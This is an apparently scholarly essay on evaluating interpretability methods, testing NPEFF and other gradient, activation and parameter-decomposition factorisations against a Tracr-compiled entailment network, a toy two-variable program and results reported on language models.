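Tracr compiled this into a transformer with 23 layers and four attention heads, in which a position can attend to later ones, unlike in a decoder-only model. The paper gives the model dimension as 25, but an ordinary compiled residual stream would have to be wider. One-hot codes for the 25 words and seven positions already need 32 dimensions, and with MLP layers 1,320 neurons wide, the 23 layers would need a stream of more than 250 dimensions to reach 23.5 million parameters. The 25 may be the width of each head.

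### A mistake in the printed program or its example

Matena and Raffel label the example about cows "entails". This is right if there are any cows, since some cows then eat grass, cows are bovines and grass is a plant. But the printed program appears to return "neutral", because the quantifiers "All" and "Some" select the third rule, which requires bovines to be a subtype of cows.

The third rule is too narrow for ordinary logic. "All S1" implies "some S2" whenever the two kinds overlap, so the rule should accept either relation between the subjects. Matena and Raffel report that the program solves the task with 100% accuracy, so the compiled code may have had a better rule than the printed one, or the labels may have followed the narrow rule and the example may be wrong. The listing is only pseudo-code, and its last step uses names such as `is_s2_subset_of_s1` where the earlier steps define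 `is_s2_subtype_of_s1`.

This probably did not affect the published scores, which depend on the words in the inputs and not on their labels. But anyone using the listing to work out which subject comparison the network reads when the quantifiers are "All" and "Some" would need to check the compiled weights.

### What the components matched

Matena and Raffel ran NPEFF on 1,616 examples, once with 32 components and once with 128. They wrote code to annotate each example with yes-or-no properties that reflect the program's variables. In the first run, 30 of the 32 components were tuned to at least one property, judging by each component's top 128 examples. In the second, 92 of the 128 components were. The counts below combine some of the paper's categories.

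| Property shared by the top 128 examples | 32 components | 128 components | Does the printed program compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 is a particular item | 20 | 30 | Yes |
| O2 is a particular item | 5 | 34 | Yes |
| O1 or O2 is a supertype of a particular item | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| O1 or O2 is a subtype of a particular item | 2 | 3 | No |
| O1 equals O2 or is a subtype of it | 1 | 12 | Yes |
| One quantifier is fixed | 0 | 25 | Yes |
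| Both quantifiers are fixed | 4 | 15 | Three of the four pairs |
| S1 equals S2 | 0 | 1 | As part of the subtype test |
| Total | 32 | 123 | |

The totals exceed the numbers of tuned components because some components have several properties. A component seems to be listed only under the most specific version of each property. In the larger run, 11 components have "All" as Q1 and a fixed Q2, but only 7 are listed under "Q1 is All".

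Particular items appearing as O1 or O2 account for 25 of the 32 entries in the smaller run and 64 of the 123 in the larger one. The program mainly compares words, but only 1 entry in the smaller run and 13 in the larger one concern a relation between a word in the premise and a word in the hypothesis.

The method does worst on the subjects, S1 and S2. The program needs to compare them for every "entails" answer, but across both runs only one component is tuned to any relation between them, and that relation is equality. Equal subjects are subtypes of each other, so the component can't distinguish the program's two subject comparisons.

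The object comparison may look better than the subject comparison partly because of the entailment rules. O1 must be a subtype of O2 in every case of entailment, so any component whose top examples all have the answer "entails" automatically counts as tuned to that relation. The required subject relation depends on the quantifiers, so the same component would count as tuned to a subject relation only if its top examples also shared that relation. Some of the 13 relational entries could therefore be components tuned to the answer rather than to the comparison.

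The quantifier results are more encouraging. Even with 32 components, NPEFF returned one for each of the four pairs of quantifiers, and the larger run also returned components for the individual quantifier values. Three of the pairs are conditions in the program's rules. The program never tests directly for the fourth, "Some" followed by "All", but its answer for that pair is always "neutral".

### Items in the program and items in the input

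An item component may correspond to a real internal variable. The subtype test computes an indicator for every item, and the network must identify two words to compare them. Such a component deserves credit under the rule Matena and Raffel chose.

The same component could also arise without any connection to the subtype test. Suppose a neuron adds up the entries $r_i$ of the residual stream with weights $w_i$, and call the sum *n*. The gradient of the output with respect to one of these weights is

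$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial w_i}=r_i\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial n}$$

This holds even for weights that the compiler set to zero. If the neuron affects the answer at all, every non-zero entry of the residual stream affects the gradient, whether or not the neuron uses that entry. So the gradient for a neuron that only combines quantifiers would still depend on which items are present.

The residual stream at the last position, where the network writes its answer, holds the one-hot codes of O2, the token there, and O1, which the program's first step copied there. The codes for S1 and S2 never reach this position, because the program moves only the results of comparing them. This difference would explain why the published breakdown has many components for particular objects and none for particular subjects, although Matena and Raffel may not have searched for subjects. The subtype test alone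 would not explain it, since it computes the same indicators for subjects and objects.

The component's direction $h_j$ could help show what the component represents. If the large entries of $h_j$ lie in the weights that compute and use the indicator for a particular item, the component describes that part of the subtype test. If they are spread over every weight that reads the item's dimension, including weights set to zero, the component mostly reflects the word's presence. For the compiled network, Matena and Raffel report only the top examples, although they used the directions to perturb language models.

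### How much the score proves

Chance can't explain the matches. Even for a property true of half the examples, the probability of a random match is 2<sup>−128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>−39</sup>. But Matena and Raffel ran no rival method or control on this network, so we don't know how well a method that ignored the computation would do. Someone could group the 1,616 inputs by O1 without running the network, and every item with at least 128 examples would give a group that passes the test.

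Assuming that the top examples came from the same 1,616 inputs, some items and some matching pairs must also have been much more common than a uniform draw would make them. If Matena and Raffel had drawn the words uniformly, each of the 23 items would be O1 in about 1,616/23 ≈ 70 examples. A component could then have 128 top examples with the same O1 only if that item were about seven standard deviations more common than expected. Similarly, O1 would equal O2 in about 70 examples, and S1 would equal S2 in about 70. Yet the published counts include components tuned to all of these properties.

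The paper does not explain how Matena and Raffel chose the examples, but they would have had a good reason not to draw them uniformly. If each item has two supertypes on average, a random word is equal to a second random word, or a subtype of it, with probability 3/23. Three of the four quantifier pairs allow entailment, so only about ¾ × (3/23)² = 1.3% of uniform examples, or 21 of 1,616, would have the answer "entails". A tester who wanted more would have to favour related words, and certain items would then tend to occur with certain answers. This would make it harder to tell whether a component corresponds to the word, the relation or the answer.

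The sample size also limits how many items the components can cover. At most 12 items can each be O1 in at least 128 of the 1,616 examples, since 13 × 128 = 1,664. The 20 components for O1 in the smaller run therefore cover at most 12 items, and at least 8 repeat an item that another component covers. In the larger run, at least 18 of the 30 components for O1 and 22 of the 34 for O2 are repeats. At least 11 of the 23 items have no component for O1 in either run.

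These repeats may still be useful, since two components could share an O1 and differ in their quantifiers, which would be a case of splitting. But they make 92 matches out of 128 a weaker result than it sounds. The 128 groups of top examples have 16,384 places in total, and there are only 1,616 examples, so an average example belongs to about ten groups.

The same rule may also be too strict for some components. If a component is active on only 60 examples, its coefficient is close to zero on the other 68 in its top 128, so it will usually fail even if it matches a variable perfectly. Narrow components are more common when there are more components, which could explain part of the drop from 94% tuned in the smaller run to 72% in the larger one. Comparing each component's coefficients with each variable on all the examples would avoid the problem.

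### Variables that leave no gradient

NPEFF may also have missed the subject comparisons because the gradients contained too little information about them. The program combines its results with "and". One common way to compute "and" for two values that are each 0 or 1 is

$$c=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

| *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* − 1 | *c* | Gradient of *c* with respect to *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
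| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle two rows the ReLU is exactly at its corner, where the slope is undefined, and standard software uses 0. The gradient therefore passes through the gate only when both inputs are 1. If a parameter *w* affects the answer only through *a*, then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial z}{\partial c}\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial w}$$

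and the whole product is zero whenever the gate is off.

For the pair "All cows eat grass. All bovines eat plants.", the object comparison succeeds and the quantifiers fit the first rule, so the answer is "neutral" only because bovines are not a subtype of cows. If *a* is the subject comparison and *b* is everything else the rule needs, this is the second row of the table. Changing *a* from 0 to 1 would change the answer, but a very small change in *a* has no effect. The Fisher matrix measures only the effects of very small changes, so it misses the comparison that decided the answer. An interchange intervention would detect it because it replaces the whole value.

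When the gate is on, the gradient does reach the subject comparison, but the comparison, the object relation and the quantifier condition are then all true. A method that works from these gradients has no examples in which the subject comparison is false and still affects the gradient, so it can't easily separate the comparison from the other conditions.

The compiled network may have used a different kind of gate. In Tracr's lookup tables, a separate neuron can stand for each pair of values, so when *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the neuron for that pair is on and some gradient gets through. Matena and Raffel do not say how their network encodes true and false, so vanishing gradients are only a possible reason for the missing subject comparisons. A tester with the compiled weights could check by computing the gradients for the weights involved in each comparison.

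The four selectors are a clearer case. Each puts almost all of its attention weight on a single position. If an attention weight is $\alpha$, its gradient with respect to its own score is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. With attention scores like those in the `frac_prevs` network, this is about $e^{-50}$, or 2 × 10<sup>−22</sup>. The weights that determine where the network attends are essential to every answer, but their gradients are practically zero on every input, so adding more examples or components would not help NPEFF find them.

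## Comparing Fisher, gradient and activation factorisations

Matena and Raffel ran only NPEFF on their compiled network, so the result doesn't show whether another factorisation would have found more of its variables. A much smaller program makes it possible to compare several methods by hand. It has two variables, $v_1$ and $v_2$, each 0 or 1, and its output is the probability

$$p=\sigma(w_1v_1+w_2v_2)$$

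where both weights are positive and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a score *z* into a probability. An ideal method would return two components, one active whenever $v_1$ is 1 and the other whenever $v_2$ is 1.

The gradient of the score with respect to the weights is $(v_1,v_2)$, so the four possible inputs have gradients (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0).

The gradient and Fisher matrix for the input (0, 0) are both zero, so a method can't scale them to length 1 and has to drop them. The network still outputs a probability of 0.5 for this input, but no change to either weight would alter it. If the score also included a bias, (0, 0) would have a nonzero gradient, but only for the bias, which every other input would share.

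The methods differ mainly in how they treat (1, 1). The table shows what each returns if the three remaining inputs are equally common. The correlations cover all four inputs, with a coefficient of 0 for (0, 0).

| Method | Component directions | Coefficients on (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Best correlation with $v_1$ and $v_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal Fisher, 2 components | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.90 and 0.90 |
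| | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0.5 | |
| Low-rank Fisher, 2 components | (0.98, 0.17) | 0.97, 0, 0.60 | 0.95 and 0.95 |
| | (0.17, 0.98) | 0, 0.97, 0.60 | |
| Low-rank Fisher, 3 components | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.58 and 0.58 |
| | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | |
| | (0.71, 0.71) | 0, 0, 1 | |
| SVD of gradients | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71, 0.71, 1 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.71, −0.71, 0 | |
| k-means, 2 clusters | (0.85, 0.35) | in, out, in | 1.00 and 0.58 |
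| | (0, 1) | out, in, out | |

### The two Fisher versions

The diagonal version recovers both variables because the diagonal for (1, 1) normalises to (½, ½), an even mix of the other two, (1, 0) and (0, 1). No other pair of directions would work, since a non-negative sum can equal (1, 0) only if every term is a multiple of (1, 0), and the same goes for (0, 1). The correlations are below 1 only because normalisation halves the coefficients on (1, 1).

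This success depends on some inputs making $v_2$ true on its own. Otherwise, (1, 0) and (½, ½) would fit just as well, and the method might return "both true" instead of $v_2$.

The result also depends on how the network stores the variables. Tracr uses 0 and 1 for yes-or-no variables, but a trained network could use −1 and 1. The squared gradients would then be the same on all four inputs, so the diagonal version could not distinguish them. The low-rank version would keep the product $v_1v_2$, so it could show whether the variables were equal but not the value of either.

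With 0 and 1, the low-rank version needs a third component for "both true", because the matrix for (1, 1) has off-diagonal entries that the other two lack. If it has only two components, each direction tilts towards the other variable to cover part of the third input. With a tilt of *t*, the directions are (cos *t*, sin *t*) and (sin *t*, cos *t*), and the total squared error is

$$2(1-\cos^4t)+1-\frac{(1+\sin2t)^2}{2+2\sin^22t}$$

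The first term is the error on the two inputs with a single true variable, and it grows as the directions tilt. The rest is the error on (1, 1), which shrinks at first. The total is 0.50 with no tilt, 0.31 at 10° and 0.49 at 20°, with a minimum very close to 10°.

A 10° tilt is a small mistake, since each direction still has a cosine of 0.98 with its variable and each component is active on the right inputs. Adding the third component reduces the reconstruction error to zero but worsens the match with the variables. The first component is now active only when $v_1$ is true and $v_2$ is false, so its correlation with $v_1$ falls from 0.95 to 0.58. A tester who chose the number of components by reconstruction error would choose three and split both variables.

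### SVD and clustering

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the direction that accounts for as much of the data's squared length as possible, then the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on. Here the gradients have the most squared length along (1, 1), so the first component is the sum of the two variables and the second, which has to be perpendicular, is their difference. Together the components contain all the information about $v_1$ and $v_2$, but neither is one of the variables.

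The directions also change with the mix of inputs. With 100 copies of (1, 0) and 50 each of (0, 1) and (1, 1), the first direction is 22.5° away from $v_1$ instead of 45°. An SVD component could therefore change when the test set changes, even though the program is the same.

K-means puts every input into exactly one cluster. With two clusters, (1, 1) must be grouped with either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and both choices fit equally well. If it is grouped with (1, 0), the first cluster matches $v_1$ perfectly, but the second contains only half of the inputs on which $v_2$ is true. A different random start could reverse the result. With three clusters, each input is in its own cluster, the same grouping that the low-rank Fisher version produces with three components.

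### A variable the program never uses

If we add a third variable, $v_3$, whose weight $w_3$ is zero, the program computes the same output as before, but the gradient of the score becomes $(v_1,v_2,v_3)$. The third entry is nonzero whenever $v_3$ is 1, because a small change in $w_3$ would then affect the output. The Fisher matrix correctly reflects this sensitivity, but a factorisation of such matrices will return $v_3$ alongside the other two variables, without showing that $v_3$ has no effect on the program's output.

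This matters for compiled models because many of their weights are zero. In the attention matrix of the `frac_prevs` network, for example, 180 of the 196 entries are zero. Suppose one nonzero weight takes $v_1$ as input and nine zero weights take $v_3$, each with a gradient of 1 when its variable is true. On an input where both variables are true, $v_3$ accounts for 90% of the squared length of the gradient. A method based on these gradients could then mostly describe variables that the network stores but does not use.

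Moving the parameters along the component's direction would not expose the problem. Changing $w_3$ alters the output only on inputs where $v_3$ is 1, so the component would look perfectly selective. An interchange intervention on $v_3$ would expose the problem, because replacing its value has no effect on the output while $w_3$ is zero.

In a compiled model, the tester can run the factorisation again without the gradients for the zero weights. Any components that disappear came from those weights. In a trained network, few weights are exactly zero, so the tester can instead multiply each gradient by its weight. In the small program this gives $(w_1v_1,w_2v_2,0)$, which removes the unused variable.

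The gradient in this program is a list of the variables' values, so a factorisation of activations would start from the same data. In a deeper network, gradients also reflect how much each neuron affects the output. They can therefore show that a neuron matters on a given input, but not which of the activations reaching it are responsible.

### Where gradient clustering works

Gradient clustering suits inputs that each depend on one mechanism. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that language models learn many separate skills, or quanta, and used gradients to group predictions by skill. They call a prediction monogenic if it depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on several, by analogy with genetic traits. In the two-variable program, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are monogenic and (1, 1) is polygenic.

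Every input in their toy task is monogenic. The task has 500 subtasks, and each input begins with 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on. That bit selects a subtask, and the correct answer is the parity of three particular bits among the 100 that follow. Because no input combines two subtasks, a method that puts each input into a single group avoids the problem k-means has above.

In ordinary text, by contrast, most predictions seem to draw on several skills. Michaud and colleagues compared language models of increasing size and found that the error on most tokens fell at several sizes. On some tokens it fell suddenly at one size, as it would if a single skill had been missing.

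Gradient clustering can recover known groups when each example has one label. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) mixed worked solutions from several teacher models and clustered them by their gradients in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The clusters identified which teacher wrote each solution with an F1 score of 98.7%. But these labels describe the source of the data, and teachers may differ in wording or format. The clusters could reflect those differences without corresponding to variables that the model computes.

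*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) applied clustering on a larger scale. It grouped passages of text using activations, gradients or both from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Many of the clusters look meaningful, and they led to attention features for familiar behaviours such as continuing a sequence. The paper calls evaluating the clusters "an important open problem".

### Six methods on language models

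In the revised version of their paper, Matena and Raffel compared six methods on language models:

- NPEFF;
- G-NPEFF, which replaces the Fisher matrix with the gradient for the label that the model predicts;
- gradient clustering, which applies k-means to the same gradients;
- sparse autoencoders trained on activations;
- SVD of gradients;
- SVD of activations.

They ran all six on two tasks with several models. In SST2, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In YAT, it classifies a question from Yahoo Answers into one of ten topics. For each component, they checked whether its top examples shared a predicted label. If not, they checked whether the examples shared a correct label, the one in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of components of each kind for SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters.

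| Method | SST2, same correct label only | YAT, same correct label only | SST2, same prediction | YAT, same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 20.9 | 1.4 | 65.2 | 20.9 |
| G-NPEFF | 20.1 | 0.1 | 64.8 | 89.8 |
| Gradient clustering | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.8 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| SVD of gradients | 1.6 | 0.0 | 10.4 | 1.3 |
| SVD of activations | 0.6 | 0.1 | 24.4 | 0.2 |

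The columns for "same correct label only" are the most important to the argument. Suppose a review praises the acting and complains about the plot. A component for praise could be strong on this review even if the model calls it negative because of the complaints. The component's top examples would then share a correct label more reliably than a prediction. Matena and Raffel therefore treat such components as a sign that a method has separated several factors behind one prediction. They take components whose top examples share a prediction to be the dominant factors. NPEFF returns a fair number of both kinds, which they consider the best fit to polygenic behaviour.

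The evidence is much stronger on SST2 than on YAT. On YAT, only 1.4% of NPEFF's components share a correct label without sharing a prediction, compared with 0.9% for the sparse autoencoder. The pattern was similar with GPT-2 Medium, where the YAT figures were 4.3% for NPEFF and 2.5% for the autoencoder.

Matena and Raffel also ran their perturbation test, which divides the change in predictions on a component's top examples by the change on random ones. For NPEFF on SmolLM2-360M, a smaller model in the same family, the ratio ranged from 13.2 to 16.5 across random seeds on SST2. On CLINC150, a task that classifies the purpose of a user's request using 151 labels, it ranged from 9.4 to 21.6. The top examples were on average slightly less sensitive than random ones to parameter changes in general, so general sensitivity can't explain these ratios.

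For GPT-2 Medium, the ratios allow a comparison between methods:

| Method | SST2 | YAT |
|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 37.0 | 34.4 |
| G-NPEFF | 37.0 | 30.6 |
| Gradient clustering | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| SVD of gradients | 14.7 | 5.4 |

The two-variable program suggests why clustering does worse. The average direction of a cluster that contains (1, 0) and (1, 1) points partly towards $v_2$. Moving the weights along this direction therefore also disturbs the input (0, 1), about a sixth as much as it disturbs (1, 0) if the two weights are equal. A Fisher component pointing along (1, 0) wouldn't disturb (0, 1) at all.

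These ratios are good evidence that NPEFF's directions and coefficients correspond to each other, and that the approximation behind them still holds for parameter changes large enough to measure. But NPEFF fits its directions to the Fisher matrices, which predict how the output responds to parameter changes, so the method comes close to optimising for a high ratio. The ratio would also be high for an unused variable like $v_3$.

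### Two labels and 151

NPEFF and G-NPEFF give almost the same results on SST2 because the task has only two labels. As on the entailment task, both labels' gradients are multiples of $\nabla z$, the gradient of the log-odds, so after normalisation the two methods factorise the same matrices. Their scores for GPT-2 Medium are identical to one decimal place, and the small gap for SmolLM2-1.7B probably comes from approximations in the calculation.

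The two-label case also explains why gradient clustering finds only shared predictions. The gradient is $(1-p)\nabla z$ if the model predicts "positive" and $-p\nabla z$ if it predicts "negative". Two reviews that depend on the same parameters but get different predictions therefore have gradients that point in opposite directions, and k-means separates them. G-NPEFF multiplies each gradient by itself, which removes the sign, so it can group the two reviews together.

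With more than two labels, the gradient for the predicted label doesn't capture every change in the output distribution. Suppose a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a small parameter change raises the second label's score by ε and lowers the third's by ε. The first label's probability stays the same to first order, so its gradient has no component in the direction of this change. The Fisher matrix also covers the other two labels, and gives an approximate divergence of ½ × (0.3 + 0.3)ε² = 0.3ε².

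The Fisher matrix for *C* labels can combine up to *C* − 1 independent directions (nine for YAT and 150 for CLINC150), but G-NPEFF keeps only one. On YAT, that direction depends heavily on the model's predicted label, and 89.8% of G-NPEFF's components share a prediction, compared with 20.9% of NPEFF's. On CLINC150, with SmolLM2-360M, about 23% of NPEFF's components share a prediction and about 20% share only a correct label.

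G-NPEFF's problem seems to come more from which direction it keeps than from keeping only one. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Matena and Raffel approximated each Fisher matrix with 64 directions, then kept only the strongest. The resulting components had an average similarity of 0.75 to those from the full version, while two full runs with different random seeds had a similarity of 0.88. The strongest direction summarises the whole output distribution, so it can reflect several likely answers at once.

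They also found a large difference between NPEFF and gradient clustering on this task, where the model is usually unsure of the answer. In 1,690 of 2,048 gradient clusters, the top 16 examples all had the same most likely next token, compared with 384 of 2,048 NPEFF components. Michaud and colleagues had used gradients only where the model was right and confident, and there the gradient for one token loses much less information.

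The full matrices take longer to compute. For YAT, one example took 3.5 seconds on a single graphics card, compared with 0.40 seconds for a gradient and 0.013 seconds for activations. The extra time would hardly matter on compiled models, so a tester could run both versions on a program with many labels.

### Labels in place of an answer key

Nobody knows which variables SmolLM2 computes, so the comparison uses dataset labels instead. A component that matched a real internal variable would get no credit if the variable was unrelated to the labels. A component could also get credit without matching any variable the model uses.

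Which method looks best depends heavily on the measure. In another experiment, Matena and Raffel trained sparse autoencoders on BERT, an older language model that they used to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Fewer than 5% of the autoencoder features were tuned to a label or a prediction, even near the end of the network, while 47.6% of NPEFF's components were tuned to a correct label and 75.7% to a prediction. But about 41% of the autoencoder features from an early layer were tuned to particular tokens. The autoencoders had found something different, most of which counts as failure when features are scored on labels. Matena and Raffel describe the two methods as complementary.

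The preference for components that share only a correct label also assumes that the model combines several factors in each prediction. This may well be true, but NPEFF makes the same assumption by writing every matrix as a sum of components. If a model used a separate mechanism for each label, gradient clustering would give the right answer but score zero on this measure.

Similar wording could also produce components of this kind. It could group the YAT questions by topic, and if the model assigned some questions in a group to the wrong topic, the group would share a correct label but not a prediction. The activation methods' low scores show that this doesn't happen automatically, but clustering the text alone would have been a useful control.

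A variable that the model stores but barely uses could have the same effect. Matena and Raffel built a classifier from the NPEFF components of SmolLM2-135M on SST2, using only components whose top examples mostly shared a correct label. It got 87.6% of the reviews right, while the model got 66.1% without examples in its prompt and 87.5% with six. So the components carried information about sentiment that the model's answers without examples didn't reflect. Matena and Raffel conclude that the examples mostly helped the model adapt to the task's format. This is plausible, but it makes these components weaker evidence of how the model reached its original answers. In the two-variable program, $v_3$ would also help a classifier if it correlated with the correct label.

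Editing the inputs tests a component more directly than the label score does. For one SST2 component, the label score showed only that all 128 top examples got a positive prediction. Most of these examples also praised a named actor or director. The average coefficient fell from 0.192 to 0.014 when Matena and Raffel had a language model rewrite the reviews to be negative, and to 0.094 when the model removed the names instead. Both properties therefore matter, but some new reviews that praised a named director or actor had a coefficient of zero, so "praise for a person's role in a film" isn't a complete description.

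Another experiment tested whether a component's top examples share parameters. Matena and Raffel trained SmolLM2-360M to change its answer to one trivia question, such as the year someone died, and keep its other answers the same. The model's output on the component's other top questions changed by a median KL divergence of 3.71 nats, compared with 0.08 for random questions. When the training also preserved the answers to twelve of the component's questions, the change on the remaining ones fell to 1.42. This shows that questions in a component interfere with each other, but the experiment compared them only with random questions, and questions with similar wording would probably interfere too.

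The shares of tuned components hardly changed with the random seed, but the components themselves did. With 512 components on SST2, the best one-to-one matching between two runs had an average similarity of 0.61 for the coefficients and 0.85 for the directions. With 32 components, the figures were 0.83 and 0.93. A single run with many components is therefore weak evidence that a particular variable is missing.

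### Coherence and steering as substitutes

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) factorises the gradients of training documents with a method closer to a sparse autoencoder. The experiment used Google's Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned on 5,000 instructions with answers. Rosser computed one gradient per document, rescaled the gradients so that the most sensitive directions wouldn't dominate, and set each to length 1. A dictionary-learning algorithm then expressed each gradient as a weighted sum of a few of 500 directions, called atoms, with a penalty on the size of the weights.

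In the two-variable program, this penalty would favour a separate atom for (1, 1). Representing the normalised gradient (0.71, 0.71) takes a weight of 0.71 on each single-variable atom, or 1.41 in total, but a weight of only 1 on an atom of its own. Sparse methods can therefore split variables in the same way as the low-rank Fisher version, although their arithmetic differs.

With no ground truth to compare against, Rosser scored each atom by its coherence, the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of its top 20 documents. Only 43 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.1, and 5 of those scored above 0.5. Those five correspond to short factual answers, grammar correction, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting into categories. Rosser considers most of the rest to be noise or overly broad mixtures.

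Coherence favours narrow components. If half of an atom's top documents were (1, 0) and half were (1, 1), it would match $v_1$ perfectly but have a coherence of only about 0.85. An atom that was active only on (1, 0) would have a coherence of 1. An atom with low coherence might therefore be noise, or it might represent a variable that many computations share.

Rosser also added atoms to the model's weights to see whether they changed its behaviour. Adding an atom for bulleted lists, which had a coherence of just 0.103, raised the share of answers with bullets from 33% to 94%, and subtracting it reduced the share to zero. The yes-or-no atom had a coherence of 0.647 but raised the corresponding behaviour only from 39% to 51%, although it could also suppress that behaviour completely. Coherence was therefore a poor guide to an atom's effect on behaviour. Even the large effects show only that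 the direction can control the behaviour, not that the original model used it, because raising $w_3$ from zero would also make the small program respond to a variable it had never used.

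## Testing methods that split a network's weights into mechanisms

Gradient-based factorisations can return a variable that the network never uses, like $v_3$ in the small program, because they describe how the output would change if the weights changed. Weight decomposition instead splits the network's existing weights into mechanisms, which are parts that the network needs on only some inputs. For example, if a network stored the fact that the sky is blue, Braun and colleagues would expect one direction in parameter space to hold it, even if that direction spanned many neurons and several layers. Removing that direction should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

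The components must sum to the network's original parameters (faithfulness), each input should need as few components as possible (minimality), and each component should span few layers and have low rank (simplicity). A rank-one matrix, for example, reads from one direction and writes to one direction.

A decomposition can satisfy faithfulness and minimality without revealing the network's mechanisms. For example, nine components could be unrelated networks, each trained for one of the original network's tasks, and a tenth could equal the original parameters minus the other nine. The ten sum to the original, and only one is needed for any given input, but none has to resemble anything inside the original network. Braun and colleagues therefore also require that removing the unneeded components, partly or completely and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged. This decomposition fails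 that requirement because the tenth component subtracts the other nine, so keeping it while removing some of them can change the output.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Checking every combination would take far too long, so Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), estimates how much each component matters. For a component $P_c$ and a network with *d* outputs $f_o$, the estimate is

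$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x)\cdot P_c\big)^2}$$

This is a first-order guess at how far the outputs would move if $P_c$ were gone. APD keeps the components with the largest attributions, setting $s_c(x)=1$ for them and 0 for the rest, and runs the network again with only those. It then minimises

$$\Big\|\theta-\sum_cP_c\Big\|^2+\beta\,D\Big(f(x|\theta),\,f\big(x\,\big|\textstyle\sum_cs_c(x)P_c\big)\Big)+\alpha\sum_cs_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

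The three terms correspond to the three conditions. *D* measures the difference between two outputs, and $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of the component's matrix in layer *l*. With *p* at or below 1, the last term pushes most singular values to zero, which keeps the rank low. The user has to choose *k*, the average number of components per input.

The first test network squeezes five inputs through two dimensions and tries to reproduce them:

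$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^TWx+b)$$

Each input is on with a probability of 5%, so the network can store all five in superposition. When only the third input is on, only the third column of *W* matters, because the other columns multiply zeros when the input is encoded and the ReLU removes the interference they cause in the output. The true mechanisms are five matrices, each with one column of *W* and zeros elsewhere. SVD cannot find all five, because *W* has rank two and so has only two singular directions.

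Braun and colleagues matched each true column to the component with the most similar column. The average cosine similarity was 0.998 in this network and 0.996 in a larger one with 40 inputs and 10 dimensions, but the recovered columns were only 89% and 94% of the true length. The smaller network was also hard to decompose. The method worked on it only after they calculated the attributions from the components instead of the original network, a change that did not help elsewhere.

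### Many functions on few neurons

In the second test, a residual network with one MLP layer learns to compute $y_i=x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 inputs with 50 neurons. The residual stream carries $x_i$ through, so the neurons only have to compute the 100 ReLUs. Each ReLU is spread across several neurons, each of which helps compute several ReLUs.

To see which neurons compute function *i*, Braun and colleagues multiplied how strongly each neuron reads input *i* by how strongly it writes to output *i*. They compared the resulting profile for the network with that of each component. For every function, APD returned a component with a similar profile. When they also removed half of the components at random, the output barely changed if the components for the active inputs remained, but changed a lot otherwise.

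But some components also computed part of a second function, and the number of these errors depended on *k*. Each of the 100 inputs is on 1% of the time, so on average one is on, but some examples have none on and others have several. With *k* = 1.28, APD had more components than it needed and split some functions across more than one. With *k* = 1, it had too few for the examples with several inputs on, and it merged more pairs of functions into single components. Splitting the 50 neurons between two layers also produced more merged components.

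Braun and colleagues wrote the weights of another network by hand, which makes it the closest of their tests to a compiled model. It approximates four trigonometric functions of one number, each with its own ten neurons and a control bit that switches it on. APD was especially hard to train on this network, and they describe the result they show as cherry-picked. Most of the weights in each component belonged to one function, but some output weights ended up in the wrong component. Some components also had non-zero weights where the network's weights are zero. These must roughly cancel when the components are added together, so faithfulness alone does not prevent individual components from containing connections that the network doesn't have.

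They suspect that APD struggled because the weights were written and not learned. If so, Tracr's networks could cause the same trouble.

### Replacing attributions with random removal

APD's attributions rely on gradients, so like Fisher matrices they can miss an attention head that puts nearly all its weight on one position. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the attributions with actual removal. Their method, SPD, first writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

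$$W^l\approx\sum_cU^l_c(V^l_c)^T$$

There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. For each one, a very small network predicts its causal importance $g_c(x)$, a number from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

$$m_c(x)=g_c(x)+(1-g_c(x))\,r_c,\qquad r_c\sim\mathcal U(0,1)$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays in full, and one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. The loss is

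$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{faith}}+\beta_1D\big(f(x|W'),f(x|W)\big)+\beta_2\mathcal L_{\mathrm{layer}}+\beta_3\sum_{l,c}|g^l_c(x)|^p$$

where $W'$ holds the masked weights and $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{layer}}$ repeats the output comparison with only one layer masked at a time. The last term rewards low importance. A subcomponent can therefore keep a high importance only if shrinking it would damage the output. SPD does not need *k*, and because it never penalises the size of the weights, it has no reason to shorten them.

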